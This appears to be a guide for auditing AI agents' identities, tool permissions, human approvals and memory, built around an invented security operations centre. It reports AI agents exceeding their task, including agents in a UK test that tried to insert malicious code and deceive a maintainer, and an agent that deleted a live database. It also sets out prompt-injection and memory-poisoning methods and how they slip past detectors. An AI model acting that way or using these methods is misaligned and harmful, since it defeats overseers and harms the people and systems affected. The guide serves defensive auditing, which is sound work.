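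The auditor can test the error rate by replaying old alerts, which the Digital Transformation Agency would call a ground truth evaluation. The number of alerts needed depends on the error threshold. An agent that wrongly closes 1% of attack alerts has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of handling 300 of them without a mistake. A test of 300 alerts with no mistakes therefore supports a claim of "below 1%" with roughly 95% confidence. A test of 50 alerts with no mistakes supports much less, since an agent with a 4% error rate would achieve that about 13% of the time. These figures assume that the alerts resemble those the SOC will face and are independent, which 300 alerts from one web server scan would not be.

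### Who is responsible for which part

Suppose hidden text in an email leads the triage agent to open the firewall to an attacker. The model's developer should have trained the model to resist such text. The security vendor should have built a harness that holds firewall changes until someone approves them. The company gave permission to edit the firewall to an agent that reads strangers' emails. An auditor who blames only the model will miss the other two failures, which the company had more power to prevent.

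The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility along similar lines. Developers assess the general risks of their models and develop defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, the organisations that put agents into service, isolate them, limit their access, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep logs. The Forum's brief treats harness and tool providers as a separate group but assigns them no specific duties, although it describes the harness as a natural point for logging and enforcement. A company that buys its harness should therefore write logging and enforcement duties into the contract. The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to define accountability with third parties for the data entering and leaving their agents.

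The ticket assistant is harder to audit because its vendor controls the model, the harness and the memory. The company can start by asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point buyers of agents to US guidance on these lists. A list of components may reveal an outdated library, but it won't reveal that the assistant can close tickets. The company should also ask the vendor for:

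- the model's name and version, with notice before either changes
- every action that the assistant can take, and the account it uses
- what it stores between sessions, for how long, and how the vendor separates one customer's data from another's
- full records of sessions that the company selects
- independent test reports, with their dates and confirmation that the tests covered the assistant

Having the company select the sessions matters because a vendor would naturally pick ones that went well. The date and coverage of a test report matter too, because a certificate for the ticketing system may predate the assistant. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, makes the related objection that an OWASP model grades how organisations deploy and govern agents without showing who validated the claims behind the grades.

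The company can also run its own test, for example by creating two similar tickets about different machines, checking whether the assistant closes one as a duplicate, and comparing the ticket history with the vendor's records. If the vendor refuses to provide evidence, the auditor should report that as a limit on the audit. The company can then switch the assistant off or, if the settings allow it, remove its permission to close tickets.

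### Whether agents need an audit of their own

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage the security of agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems, so established practices such as access management and incident response apply to them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that agents create security problems those frameworks "were not designed to address", because models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict. This is the best argument for a separate audit, although the Forum doesn't call for one.

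An ordinary security audit would find a lot at the invented company. A review of accounts would reveal the pilot's key and the triage agent's ability to edit the firewall. A review of change approvals would show whether anyone had authorised the agent's firewall edits, and a good review of suppliers would probably find the ticket assistant.

But the same audit could easily approve the notes store. A database review checks which accounts can write to the store, and only the harness's account can. Yet when the agent summarises a stranger's email in a note, the stranger has also influenced the store's contents. The audit could also miss the web reader, because the reader has no account in the company's systems. And if the security vendor replaced the model behind the harness, the company's own change records might not include the change.

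The existing frameworks largely cover untrusted input and changes by suppliers if auditors apply them properly, but auditors are unlikely to think of a note as untrusted input unless the criteria explicitly include notes. The Forum also accepts that existing frameworks remain relevant to infrastructure, and that conventional controls suit the tools an agent can reach and the environment it runs in.

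A single audit with extra criteria for agents seems the better choice. With two audits, the firewall team's auditor and the agent's auditor might each assume that the other had checked the approvals. A specialist may still need to run some of the tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) takes a similar approach to incidents in which AI systems act outside their instructions. Its ten voluntary practices refer throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but they also address new problems arising from agents' autonomy and hacking ability. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

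### What the published checklists cover

Four published sources can help an auditor write the extra criteria, though one of them isn't ready for agents.

| Source | What it directs an auditor to | Use at the invented company | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ways that agents fail or attackers misuse them | Poisoned notes, misuse of the firewall tool | No heading for agents missing from the inventory |
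| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use | Hostile text in emails and logs | Harm without an attacker |
| NIST control overlays | Security controls to put in place and check | None yet | No published draft for agents |
| Australian addendum | Ownership, design, testing, monitoring and retirement | Missing owners, the pilot's leftover key | Some important items are only recommendations |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its ten risks to real incidents, such as the Replit database deletion, which it lists under rogue agents. The other nine risks are hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, and people trusting an agent's confident explanation too readily. An auditor can check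 each risk against the pass criteria to find gaps. For example, the criteria above don't cover persuasive explanations, although the SOC's analysts rely on tickets that the triage agent writes.

ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is more useful for choosing tests. The Five Eyes agencies warned in May 2026 that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models focused on weaknesses in models and might miss attacks specific to agents. That criticism was already becoming outdated. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that a project ending with the April updates had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies, and had expanded coverage of agents. The security firm Zenity, which worked with MITRE on 14 agent techniques, lists manipulating an agent's context and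 memory among them. A filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps an auditor with time for only a few tests. ATLAS now changes monthly, so the scope statement should record the date of the release used.

MITRE has also added AI techniques to ATT&CK, its general catalogue of attackers' methods (*Updates*, 2026). This somewhat supports the view that existing frameworks can absorb the new risks.

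NIST's overlays for AI agents would be the most natural basis for an audit within an existing framework, but they aren't available yet. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project because a presidential order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as credit scoring. No vendor can therefore comply with NIST's agent overlays yet, whatever it claims. Auditors can use SP 800-53 itself in the meantime. NIST (2026) has also published a draft classification of attacks with a new index for agents, and is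 taking comments until 18 December.

The Australian addendum is the closest of the four to an audit programme because it has numbered criteria. It binds only government agencies, but a company could adopt it. The auditor should note which criteria are mandatory ("must") and which are recommended ("should"). The Digital Transformation Agency requires each agent to have its own identity, but only recommends listing all its tools. It also only recommends rules on what an agent may store in memory, although it requires that memory to be tested and monitored. A company that adopts the addendum should make the tool list and the memory rules mandatory too, because an auditor can't check the rest without them.

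### When to reopen the audit

An audit describes the agent as it was during the audit period. Digital NSW asks owners to watch for changes to models, prompts, logic and other components that may affect an agent's behaviour, and to review and re-approve changes to its tools, data and connectors. The Digital Transformation Agency also includes changes to the agent's constraints and authorisations. Reopening the full audit for every edit would be impractical, so the scope statement should specify which changes require it. A reasonable rule is to reopen the audit when a change replaces the model or harness, adds to what the agent can read, change or remember, or removes a human approval.

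The auditor needs to repeat only the parts of the audit that the change affects. If the model changes, the auditor needs to replay the 300 attack alerts, even if the developer describes the update as minor, but doesn't need to repeat the review of owners. If the agent gets a new tool, the auditor needs to review its permissions again and check what it could do by combining the new tool with those it already has. For example, if the SOC let the triage agent send emails, text from the phishing mailbox could influence messages to customers. If the agent gets a new memory store, the auditor needs to find out who can influence its contents and which sessions will read them.

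Auditors should also reopen the audit when an agent is given more autonomy, even if every component stays the same. The Digital Transformation Agency bars agencies from moving an agent beyond early stages until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security suit its level of autonomy. If the SOC stopped requiring an analyst's approval before the triage agent isolates a machine, an error that the analyst used to catch could disconnect the payroll server.

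A vendor may replace a model or switch on a new feature without anyone at the company deciding on it, as the ticketing vendor did. Contracts can require notice of such changes, and the auditor can compare the model versions in the session records with the version in the scope statement. Repeating the search of all five records every quarter would catch some of the changes that these checks miss. The company should also reopen the audit after an incident, and on a fixed date because attackers' methods change even when the agent doesn't.

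An agent needs a final check when it is retired. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to shut down a retired agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. If the SOC had done this in May, the pilot's key would no longer have worked. Before anyone deletes the logs, the owner should confirm that no law or open investigation requires the company to keep them.

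## How to audit identities and tool permissions

In the invented company, the retired pilot's key kept working for about six months because no one withdrew it. An auditor therefore has to compare each agent's access, which is what its credentials, tools and network connections let it do, with its authority, which is what the organisation has decided it may do. The comparison starts with identity, because the auditor can't judge an action without knowing which agent took it and for whom.

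### How an agent proves who it is

When the triage agent changes a firewall rule, it presents a credential, such as a key or a token, and the firewall logs the identity that goes with it. A company can arrange this in four ways, each of which leaves a different gap:

| Arrangement | Who appears in the firewall's log | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity | The agent | Which person or alert led to the change |
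| The agent borrows an employee's login | The employee | Whether the employee or the agent made the change |
| Several agents share a service account | The account | Which agent made the change |
| The agent holds a delegated token | The agent and, if the token names them, the person it acts for | Whether that person wanted this particular change |

A delegated token lets software use part of someone's access. Many of these tokens follow OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. Their limits are usually coarse. For example, a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

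Borrowed logins are the worst of the four for attribution, because an employee can plausibly blame the agent for anything done under their name. They are also common, according to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*. The same problem arises when an agent runs on someone's laptop under their user account.

An agent with its own identity can still have a weak credential. Anyone who copies a permanent key can use it, and NIST warns that such keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want each agent to have unique cryptographic keys and to prove its identity before every privileged call.

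To see which arrangement a company uses, the auditor can have the agent make a harmless change and then read the entry in the target system's log. For the triage agent, the entry shows a service account that no other agent uses, so the agent effectively has its own identity. The entry doesn't show on whose behalf the agent acted. Most of the agent's sessions start with an alert rather than a person's request, so the nearest thing to a responsible person is the owner who approved the agent's rules. The records should link the change to the alert and to the version of the rules in force. If an employee's ticket started the session, the records should also name the employee.

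Many companies probably can't yet trace agents' actions to a responsible person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could do so in all their environments. They treat such figures as indicative, since the surveys' publishers may have a commercial interest.

### Why delegation between agents strains the standards

Suppose an analyst asks the triage agent whether anyone in the accounts department has visited a suspicious website, and the harness gives the log search to a sub-agent. The triage agent passes on a shortened version of the request. The sub-agent searches with a credential that identifies the harness, but not the analyst or the accounts department. The log system accepts the search because the credential is valid. If the sub-agent also searches the chief executive's records, the credential doesn't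 show that this went beyond the request.

Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate and passes every formal check. In a sound chain, authority can only narrow at each handover. If the analyst may search the accounts department's logs, the triage agent should get no more than that while it works for the analyst, and the sub-agent might get access to only one laptop's logs for an hour. Some tokens enforce this by letting each holder add restrictions but not remove them.

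Published standards supply parts of such a chain. One OAuth extension lets a service exchange one token for another to act on someone's behalf, and a second can limit a token to a specific transaction. But no standard defines how to translate a request such as "look into this alert" into a list of permitted searches. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents connect to tools, covers only the step between one client and one tool server. Surapani and colleagues assessed MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative workflow between two companies, and found that none could guarantee that authority narrows from one agent to the next.

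The Frontier Model Forum attributes the difficulty to the older standards being designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine identity. An agent chooses its actions as it goes and may act for several parties at once.

NIST's concept paper leaves these problems open. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege (only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it) when no one can fully predict what an agent will have to do. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to the person who approves that action. The proposed project covers agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the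 NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the responses on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments.

Other drafts are no closer to becoming standards. Surapani and colleagues found that OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorisation is based on, was still a draft as of 16 August 2026. The document with the broadest coverage of agents was an individual submission that no standards working group had adopted.

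An auditor therefore has no finished standard for delegation between agents and has to write a criterion. For the SOC, it could require that every sub-agent have only permissions that its parent also has, and that each of the sub-agent's calls reference the parent session and the original request. The auditor can test the first part by having the web reader attempt a log search. The log system should reject the search, since the web reader's only job is to open web pages.

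### A case of access wider than authority

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

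No agent broke out of the test environment. The institute had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. No one had told the agents to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

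Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face. The distinction is useful to an auditor because the institute's containment would have passed a test.

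Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, wants every action to carry proof of who authorised it and for what. That would help in long chains of agents, but a much simpler control, a list of permitted download sites, would probably have stopped most of these actions. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It is now adding them to this kind of test, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

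We can't infer much about agents in ordinary use from the rate of 10 in 122, because the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left behind. But the problem persists in newer models. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

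The invented SOC has a smaller version of the same mismatch. Its web reader only needs to check whether an address is dangerous, but it can open any page on the internet and follow any link.

### What each tool can do in fact

A model uses a tool's description to decide when to use the tool. Surapani and colleagues give three reasons why an auditor shouldn't rely on that description as a list of what the tool can do. A supplier may write a misleading description on purpose. The description may leave out side effects or who can receive a message, or the tool may have changed since someone wrote it.

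The auditor can start with the system that the tool reaches. The mail server's settings show what the triage agent's credential allows, whatever the tool's name suggests. The auditor then reads the harness's configuration to see which of those actions the model can request, and tries each one on test data. Software can also help with this work. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a research system that reconstructs what tools do from their code and usage records.

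At the invented company, the tool that reads the phishing mailbox can only read mail, as its description says, but its credential also allows sending, forwarding and deleting mail. The harness doesn't expose those actions to the model, so a prompt injection can't trigger them through the current tool. An attacker who stole the credential could use all of them, and so could the agent after an update that added a "reply" function. The auditor should count them as part of the agent's access.

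The findings are valid only while the tool stays the same, so the auditor should record each tool's version and a hash of its description, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Because a supplier can also change a tool's behaviour without changing its description, the auditor should repeat the tests after every update.

### Comparing grants with use

The triage agent's seven tools carry 31 permissions. To see which ones it needs, the auditor counts the uses of each over the 90 days of the audit period, taking the counts from the target systems' own logs:

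| Tool | Permissions held | Used in 90 days | Permissions with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | 4 | 1 | Change an alert's severity, suppress alerts, edit detection rules |
| Read phishing mailbox | 5 | 1 | Send, forward and delete mail, create mail rules |
| Search logs | 5 | 2 | Export in bulk, delete entries, change storage settings |
| Look up on the web | 2 | 1 | Submit forms |
| Update tickets | 6 | 3 | Delete tickets, reassign them, change who can read them |
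| Isolate a machine | 4 | 2 | Isolate a server, run commands on a machine |
| Edit firewall rules | 5 | 1 | Allow traffic, delete rules, reorder rules, cut off a network segment |
| Total | 31 | 11 | 20 |

The agent used 11 of its 31 permissions, so the other 20, or 65%, are candidates for removal. The percentage depends partly on how finely each system divides its permissions, and it doesn't measure risk. The unused permission to run commands on any machine is riskier than the three unused ticket permissions combined. The permission to delete log entries should be removed immediately, because the agent could use it to erase evidence of its own actions.

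An agent may not need a permission it has used, because it may have used it only when an attacker or a mistaken instruction led it to. The auditor should therefore review a sample of the uses as well as count them. A permission that the agent does need may still be too broad. If the agent can search every log in the company but has only ever searched network and login records, the SOC can narrow the permission to those two sources.

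Lack of use is good evidence that a routine permission is unnecessary, but weak evidence that an emergency one is. If the SOC needed a permission about once a week, at random times, the probability of no use in 90 days would be about 3 in a million. If it needed the permission about once a year, the probability would be 78%. For example, the SOC may need to cut off a network segment only when ransomware is spreading. The auditor should therefore ask the owner to name the emergency that each unused permission is for. In the example, the SOC can name one for isolating a server and one for cutting off a segment, so it removes the other 18 permissions.

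The agent doesn't have to hold these two permissions all the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. A separate service issues these credentials when the agent needs them, and they soon expire. If the SOC had two such emergencies in the 90 days and each credential lasted 15 minutes, the agent would hold the permissions for half an hour instead of 2,160 hours. An attacker who copied the agent's everyday credential would not get these permissions with it.

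This works only if something other than the model's request triggers the credential, because hidden text can lead an agent to request emergency powers as easily as a log search. The issuing service could require an analyst's approval or a ransomware alert from a separate detection system. Analysts also need a way to cut off the segment themselves if the service fails during an attack, and the SOC should rehearse both routes. Issuing a credential for each use may not be worth the trouble for permissions the agent uses hundreds of times a day. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting and withdrawing access for each task makes agents less useful for recurring work.

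### Tracing combinations of tools

Permissions that are safe individually can still allow harm when an agent uses several in sequence. The triage agent is allowed to search the logs and look up web addresses. If hidden text causes it to put an employee's name and login history into an address it looks up, the data leaves the company through two permitted actions.

The agent's original 31 permissions form 465 possible pairs. The 13 left after the removals, including the two emergency ones, form 78. An auditor can shorten the work further by marking which permissions let in outsiders' text, read company data, change something, or send something out, and then examining the routes from the first two kinds to the last two.

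Some combinations of tool permissions can reveal information without sending anything outside the organisation. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. For example, an analyst who can't open personnel investigations might ask the triage agent to summarise unusual activity. The agent could link tickets to login records and reveal which colleague is under investigation, which neither source would show alone.

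Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that did more than partly limit what an agent can gain by combining permitted access, so auditors can't expect a product to solve this problem. One partial method labels data by its source and blocks labelled data from reaching certain tools. A narrower rule may be enough for the web lookup. The harness could allow a lookup only if the address appears, character for character, in the alert or in a reported email, so that the model can't add anything to it. An attacker could still choose the address in the email, but couldn't add data from the logs to it.

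### Testing when access is decided and whether it ends

A system can check an agent's permissions at every call, or check them once and reuse the result. Stored results go out of date, and the attacker in the six agencies' support-agent scenario benefited from outdated permission decisions. Documentation may not show which method a system uses, but a short test will. The auditor starts a session on test data, lets the agent run a search, withdraws its permission to search, and has it try again. If the second search succeeds, the system is relying on an old decision, and the auditor should measure how long after the withdrawal searches still succeed.

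Vendors may argue that remembered answers are faster. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full check of the task, the chain of delegation and the source of the data may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, the triage agent's 12 calls would add 1.2 seconds to each alert, which hardly matters in an investigation. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls while someone waits.

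What a check can catch also depends on where it runs. A check inside the harness can use information about which alert the agent is working on and what it has read, but it misses calls that bypass the harness. A check at the firewall covers every call, but usually the only information it has is that the credential is valid. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position provides both a view of the whole task and control of the boundary, so they recommend several layers. The auditor can test the outer layer by using the agent's credential to send the firewall a harmless request from outside the harness, which the firewall should refuse.

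Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or a task's authority, needs its own test. In one benchmark scenario proposed by Surapani and colleagues, an agent has permission to query a database for an hour, but the permission is revoked after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, and queries before minute 45 must succeed, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would pass. The scenario also covers a query that is already running when permission is revoked, and an agent that kept a copy of its credential.

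For the triage agent, the auditor could add the web reader to the test. If an analyst stops a session, any sub-agents the session started should stop too. The auditor should also record how long revocation takes. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a one-hour token may keep working for the rest of the hour after the company cancels it. A delay of a few minutes may be acceptable for reading tickets but probably isn't for firewall changes.

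### The test of three properties

Tracing every combination takes time, but a simpler test identifies the agents that most need it. The test checks whether an agent can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum warns against combining these three properties, and Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that together they can let an attacker steal data. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three properties blocks this attack.

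For the triage agent, removing each has a different price:

| Property to remove | What the SOC would have to do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Take away the logs, the mailbox and most tickets | Nearly all the evidence, so the agent could no longer investigate |
| Untrusted content | Keep out emails, web pages, and any alert or log entry with outsiders' text | The phishing reports and most signs of an attack |
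| Outside communication | Switch off the web lookup and any other route out | Fresh information about unfamiliar addresses |

Outside communication is the easiest to give up. The SOC could replace the live lookup with a downloaded list of dangerous addresses, but the list might not yet include the new address in the laptop case. The SOC would also have to close less obvious routes, since the mailbox credential could send mail and a firewall change could open a path to an outside server. An auditor who applied the test only to the tools' descriptions would miss the mailbox route.

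A company can also narrow a property without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that encounters hidden instructions to forward sensitive messages. Its owner could let the agent read only mail from trusted senders, open only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. The first restriction would not work for a phishing mailbox, which exists to collect mail from untrusted senders, but the SOC can limit where the agent sends data.

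Willison's test concerns data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be able to do serious damage. Even if the SOC closes every route by which data could leave the company, a hidden instruction in an email could make the triage agent isolate the payroll server.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by widening the outside-communication property to cover any ability to "change state or communicate externally". It recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The triage agent would break this stricter rule even without its web lookup, because it can isolate machines, edit the firewall and close tickets. To comply, the SOC would have to split the agent in two. One agent would read the evidence and recommend an action in a fixed format, and a second would carry out the action without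 seeing any text from strangers. The split helps only if something checks the recommendation, since the first agent may have been deceived.

Neither test covers harm that occurs without an attacker. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database with no hostile text involved. Meta's rule also applies to each session separately, but the triage agent's notes can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next. An auditor can use both tests to decide which agents to examine first, but should still examine the agents that pass.

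### Human approval and its limits

If the SOC can't remove a dangerous combination, it can require a person's approval before the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. Surapani and colleagues also recommend approval for external messages, payments, software deployments and changes to permissions.

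Designers or operators, not the agent, should choose which actions need approval, and an auditor should check that the agent can't influence that choice indirectly. Suppose the harness asks for approval only when the model labels a firewall change "high risk". If the model is deceived into labelling a change "routine", no one will be asked to approve it. The SOC's harness should therefore hold every firewall change for approval, regardless of the model's label. One item on Surapani and colleagues' checklist for new deployments is whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and they believe most deployments would struggle with that item.

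The usual objection to approval steps is that reviewers stop reading the requests and click "allow". NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send an employee repeated login requests until the employee approves one to make them stop. Users develop the same habit when an agent keeps asking for approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such approvals may create an "illusion of oversight". This can be worse than having no approval step, because the records will list a person as having considered each action even if they did not.

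One option is to require approval for fewer actions. If the triage agent needed approval for each of its 24,000 daily calls and an analyst spent ten seconds on each, the approvals would take about 67 hours a day. If it needed approval only for isolations and firewall changes, and there were 40 of those a day, analysts could spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a course of action in advance. These suit predictable work better than investigations, where each result determines the next step.

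Another response is to give reviewers more information. A box that only asks "Allow this action?" leaves out what they need to know. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the exact operation and its target, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of the agent's authority. The reviewer could then approve once, narrow the action or refuse. For a firewall change in the SOC, the most useful detail might be that the idea came from an email in the phishing mailbox. The harness should supply these facts from its own records, because a deceived agent would write a persuasive but misleading summary.

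Both replies are sensible but unproven. Surapani and colleagues regard the right number of prompts as an open research problem, and the Forum wants more study of how fatigue affects oversight. People also can't approve every important decision. An analyst who had to approve each alert closure would be repeating the triage, so the SOC needs people to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts instead.

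An auditor can measure how well approval works in a SOC. The records should show how long each reviewer took and how often they refused. A reviewer who approved 400 requests in a row, typically within three seconds, probably wasn't reading them, although a good agent may produce few requests that deserve refusal. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the auditor can agree with the SOC's management to insert 20 harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as isolating a machine that the alert doesn't mention. If reviewers approve six of them, approval is stopping roughly 70% of bad requests, give or take about 20 percentage points because the sample is small. The company should then set hard limits for bad requests that reviewers miss, such as preventing the agent from isolating the payroll server.

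## How to audit what an agent remembers

Approvals and hard limits restrict what the triage agent can do, but its notes influence what it concludes. If a note wrongly lists an attacker's address as a trusted scanner, the agent may close every alert about that address. The agent needs permission to close alerts, and no analyst would have to approve these closures. The text that led to the note might be weeks old by then, so the sessions that closed the alerts might contain nothing suspicious except the note itself. An auditor therefore has to trace where the agent's memory entries came from and which decisions relied on them.

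### Which stores count as memory

The scope statement lists one memory for the triage agent, the shared notes store. An auditor will often find others:

| Store | Example in a SOC | How a false entry can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | Transcripts, or summaries that the harness makes when a session grows too long | A summary keeps an outsider's claim but drops who made it |
| Saved notes and preferences | A note that an address belongs to a phishing campaign | The agent decides that something it read is worth keeping |
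| Searchable documents | Playbooks and old incident reports | Someone adds or edits a document |
| Past task solutions | The steps that resolved an earlier malware alert | The agent records a bad session as a success |
| Shared places | Tickets, folders and chat channels | Anyone with write access adds text, or copies in an outsider's |

Shared places are easy to miss because they can serve as memory without anyone intending it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, agents reused what an earlier agent had left behind. In the invented SOC, the triage agent writes its conclusions in tickets that later sessions read, so the auditor should add the tickets to the scope statement's memory row. The auditor can find other shared places by comparing where each agent can write with where each agent can read.

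Saved solutions to past tasks can be especially harmful because an agent follows their steps rather than just taking them into account. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that also revise their stored procedures after each use. These agents treat any step that ran without an error as confirmed, even if an attacker added it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which an agent records a harmful action as a successful experience because nothing penalised the action.

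### One note, from writing to effect

On 6 October, an email reaches the phishing mailbox with the false claim that the address 203.0.113.40 belongs to a scanner the company has hired to look for weaknesses. The triage agent investigates the email and, before the session closes, saves a note that the address is a trusted scanner.

The agent wrote the note because its standing instructions tell it to save anything useful for later investigations, and the model classed the claim as useful. Dash and colleagues identify three other ways agents write to memory: someone explicitly tells the agent to remember something, the harness condenses a long session into a summary, or the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. An auditor should find out which of these the harness allows, because the model selects what to keep unless someone has made an explicit request.

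An agent can change the meaning of information when it stores it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads about a payment procedure valid until 30 June and stores the procedure without the date. On 13 July, the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

The scanner note has no effect until a relevant alert arrives. On 20 October, the SOC receives an alert about failed logins from 203.0.113.40, and the harness searches the store for related notes and adds this one to the context window. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured this step with six models. A memory manager retrieved planted entries for 90% to 98% of later tasks on a related subject, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A few weeks of normal behaviour are therefore poor evidence that a store has no planted entries.

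Finally, the model treats the note as an earlier finding and closes the alert. This doesn't always happen. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content remained in memory after the first session in 84.2% of cases, and the agent recalled it in 76.1%. It influenced a decision in 53.7% and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recall and influence, so an auditor who finds a false note in a session's context still has to establish whether it changed the outcome.

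### Three classes of memory poisoning

The scanner note is harmful by itself, and a reviewer who checked it against the company's list of scanners would reject it. An attacker could also spread the claim over three notes. The first records that the company has hired a testing firm, the second that the firm's scans need no investigation, and the third that the firm uses a certain address. Each looks reasonable alone, but an agent that retrieves all three will close the alert. A third kind of attack uses an entry that does nothing until a condition is met, such as the end of the month or an alert about a particular server.

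Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested these three classes with 1,227 cases, ten models and three kinds of store. The figures are the average share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's intended response:

| Class | No defence | Consistency check at writing | Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by itself | 45.4% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 3.9% |
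| Harmful together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| Acts under a later condition | 76.7% | 27.8% | 71.8% | 14.2% |

Checking entries as the agent saved them stopped nearly nine tenths of the otherwise successful attacks in which one entry was harmful by itself, but less than two thirds of those in the other classes. The check can compare a new entry only with what is already in the store. The entries that will make it harmful may not exist yet, and the condition that activates it may not occur for months. Rejecting everything that might become harmful would also reject much of what makes memory useful. Ranking entries by source worked best against attacks that combined several entries, probably because such an attack fails if even one piece doesn't reach the model.

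The delay also defeats filters that look for prompt injection. On 20 October, the incoming text is an ordinary alert, and the false claim comes from the agent's own store. A filter could have checked the claim when it arrived two weeks earlier, but it looked like business information then. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on attempts to poison memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attempts that contained telltale signs such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports a wider gap for the same method on a different model, which caught 85% of attempts in commanding language but only 6% of politely worded ones.

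### What makes an agent easy to poison

Models differ widely in how often they store planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to plant false memories intended to change an agent's later actions. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of these false memories and GPT-5.4 stored 97.0%. But once a planted memory was in its context during a related task, Sonnet still acted on it 60% of the time, compared with 79% to 89% for the other five models. A company that switches to a model that stores fewer planted memories should therefore also check the memories that the old model stored.

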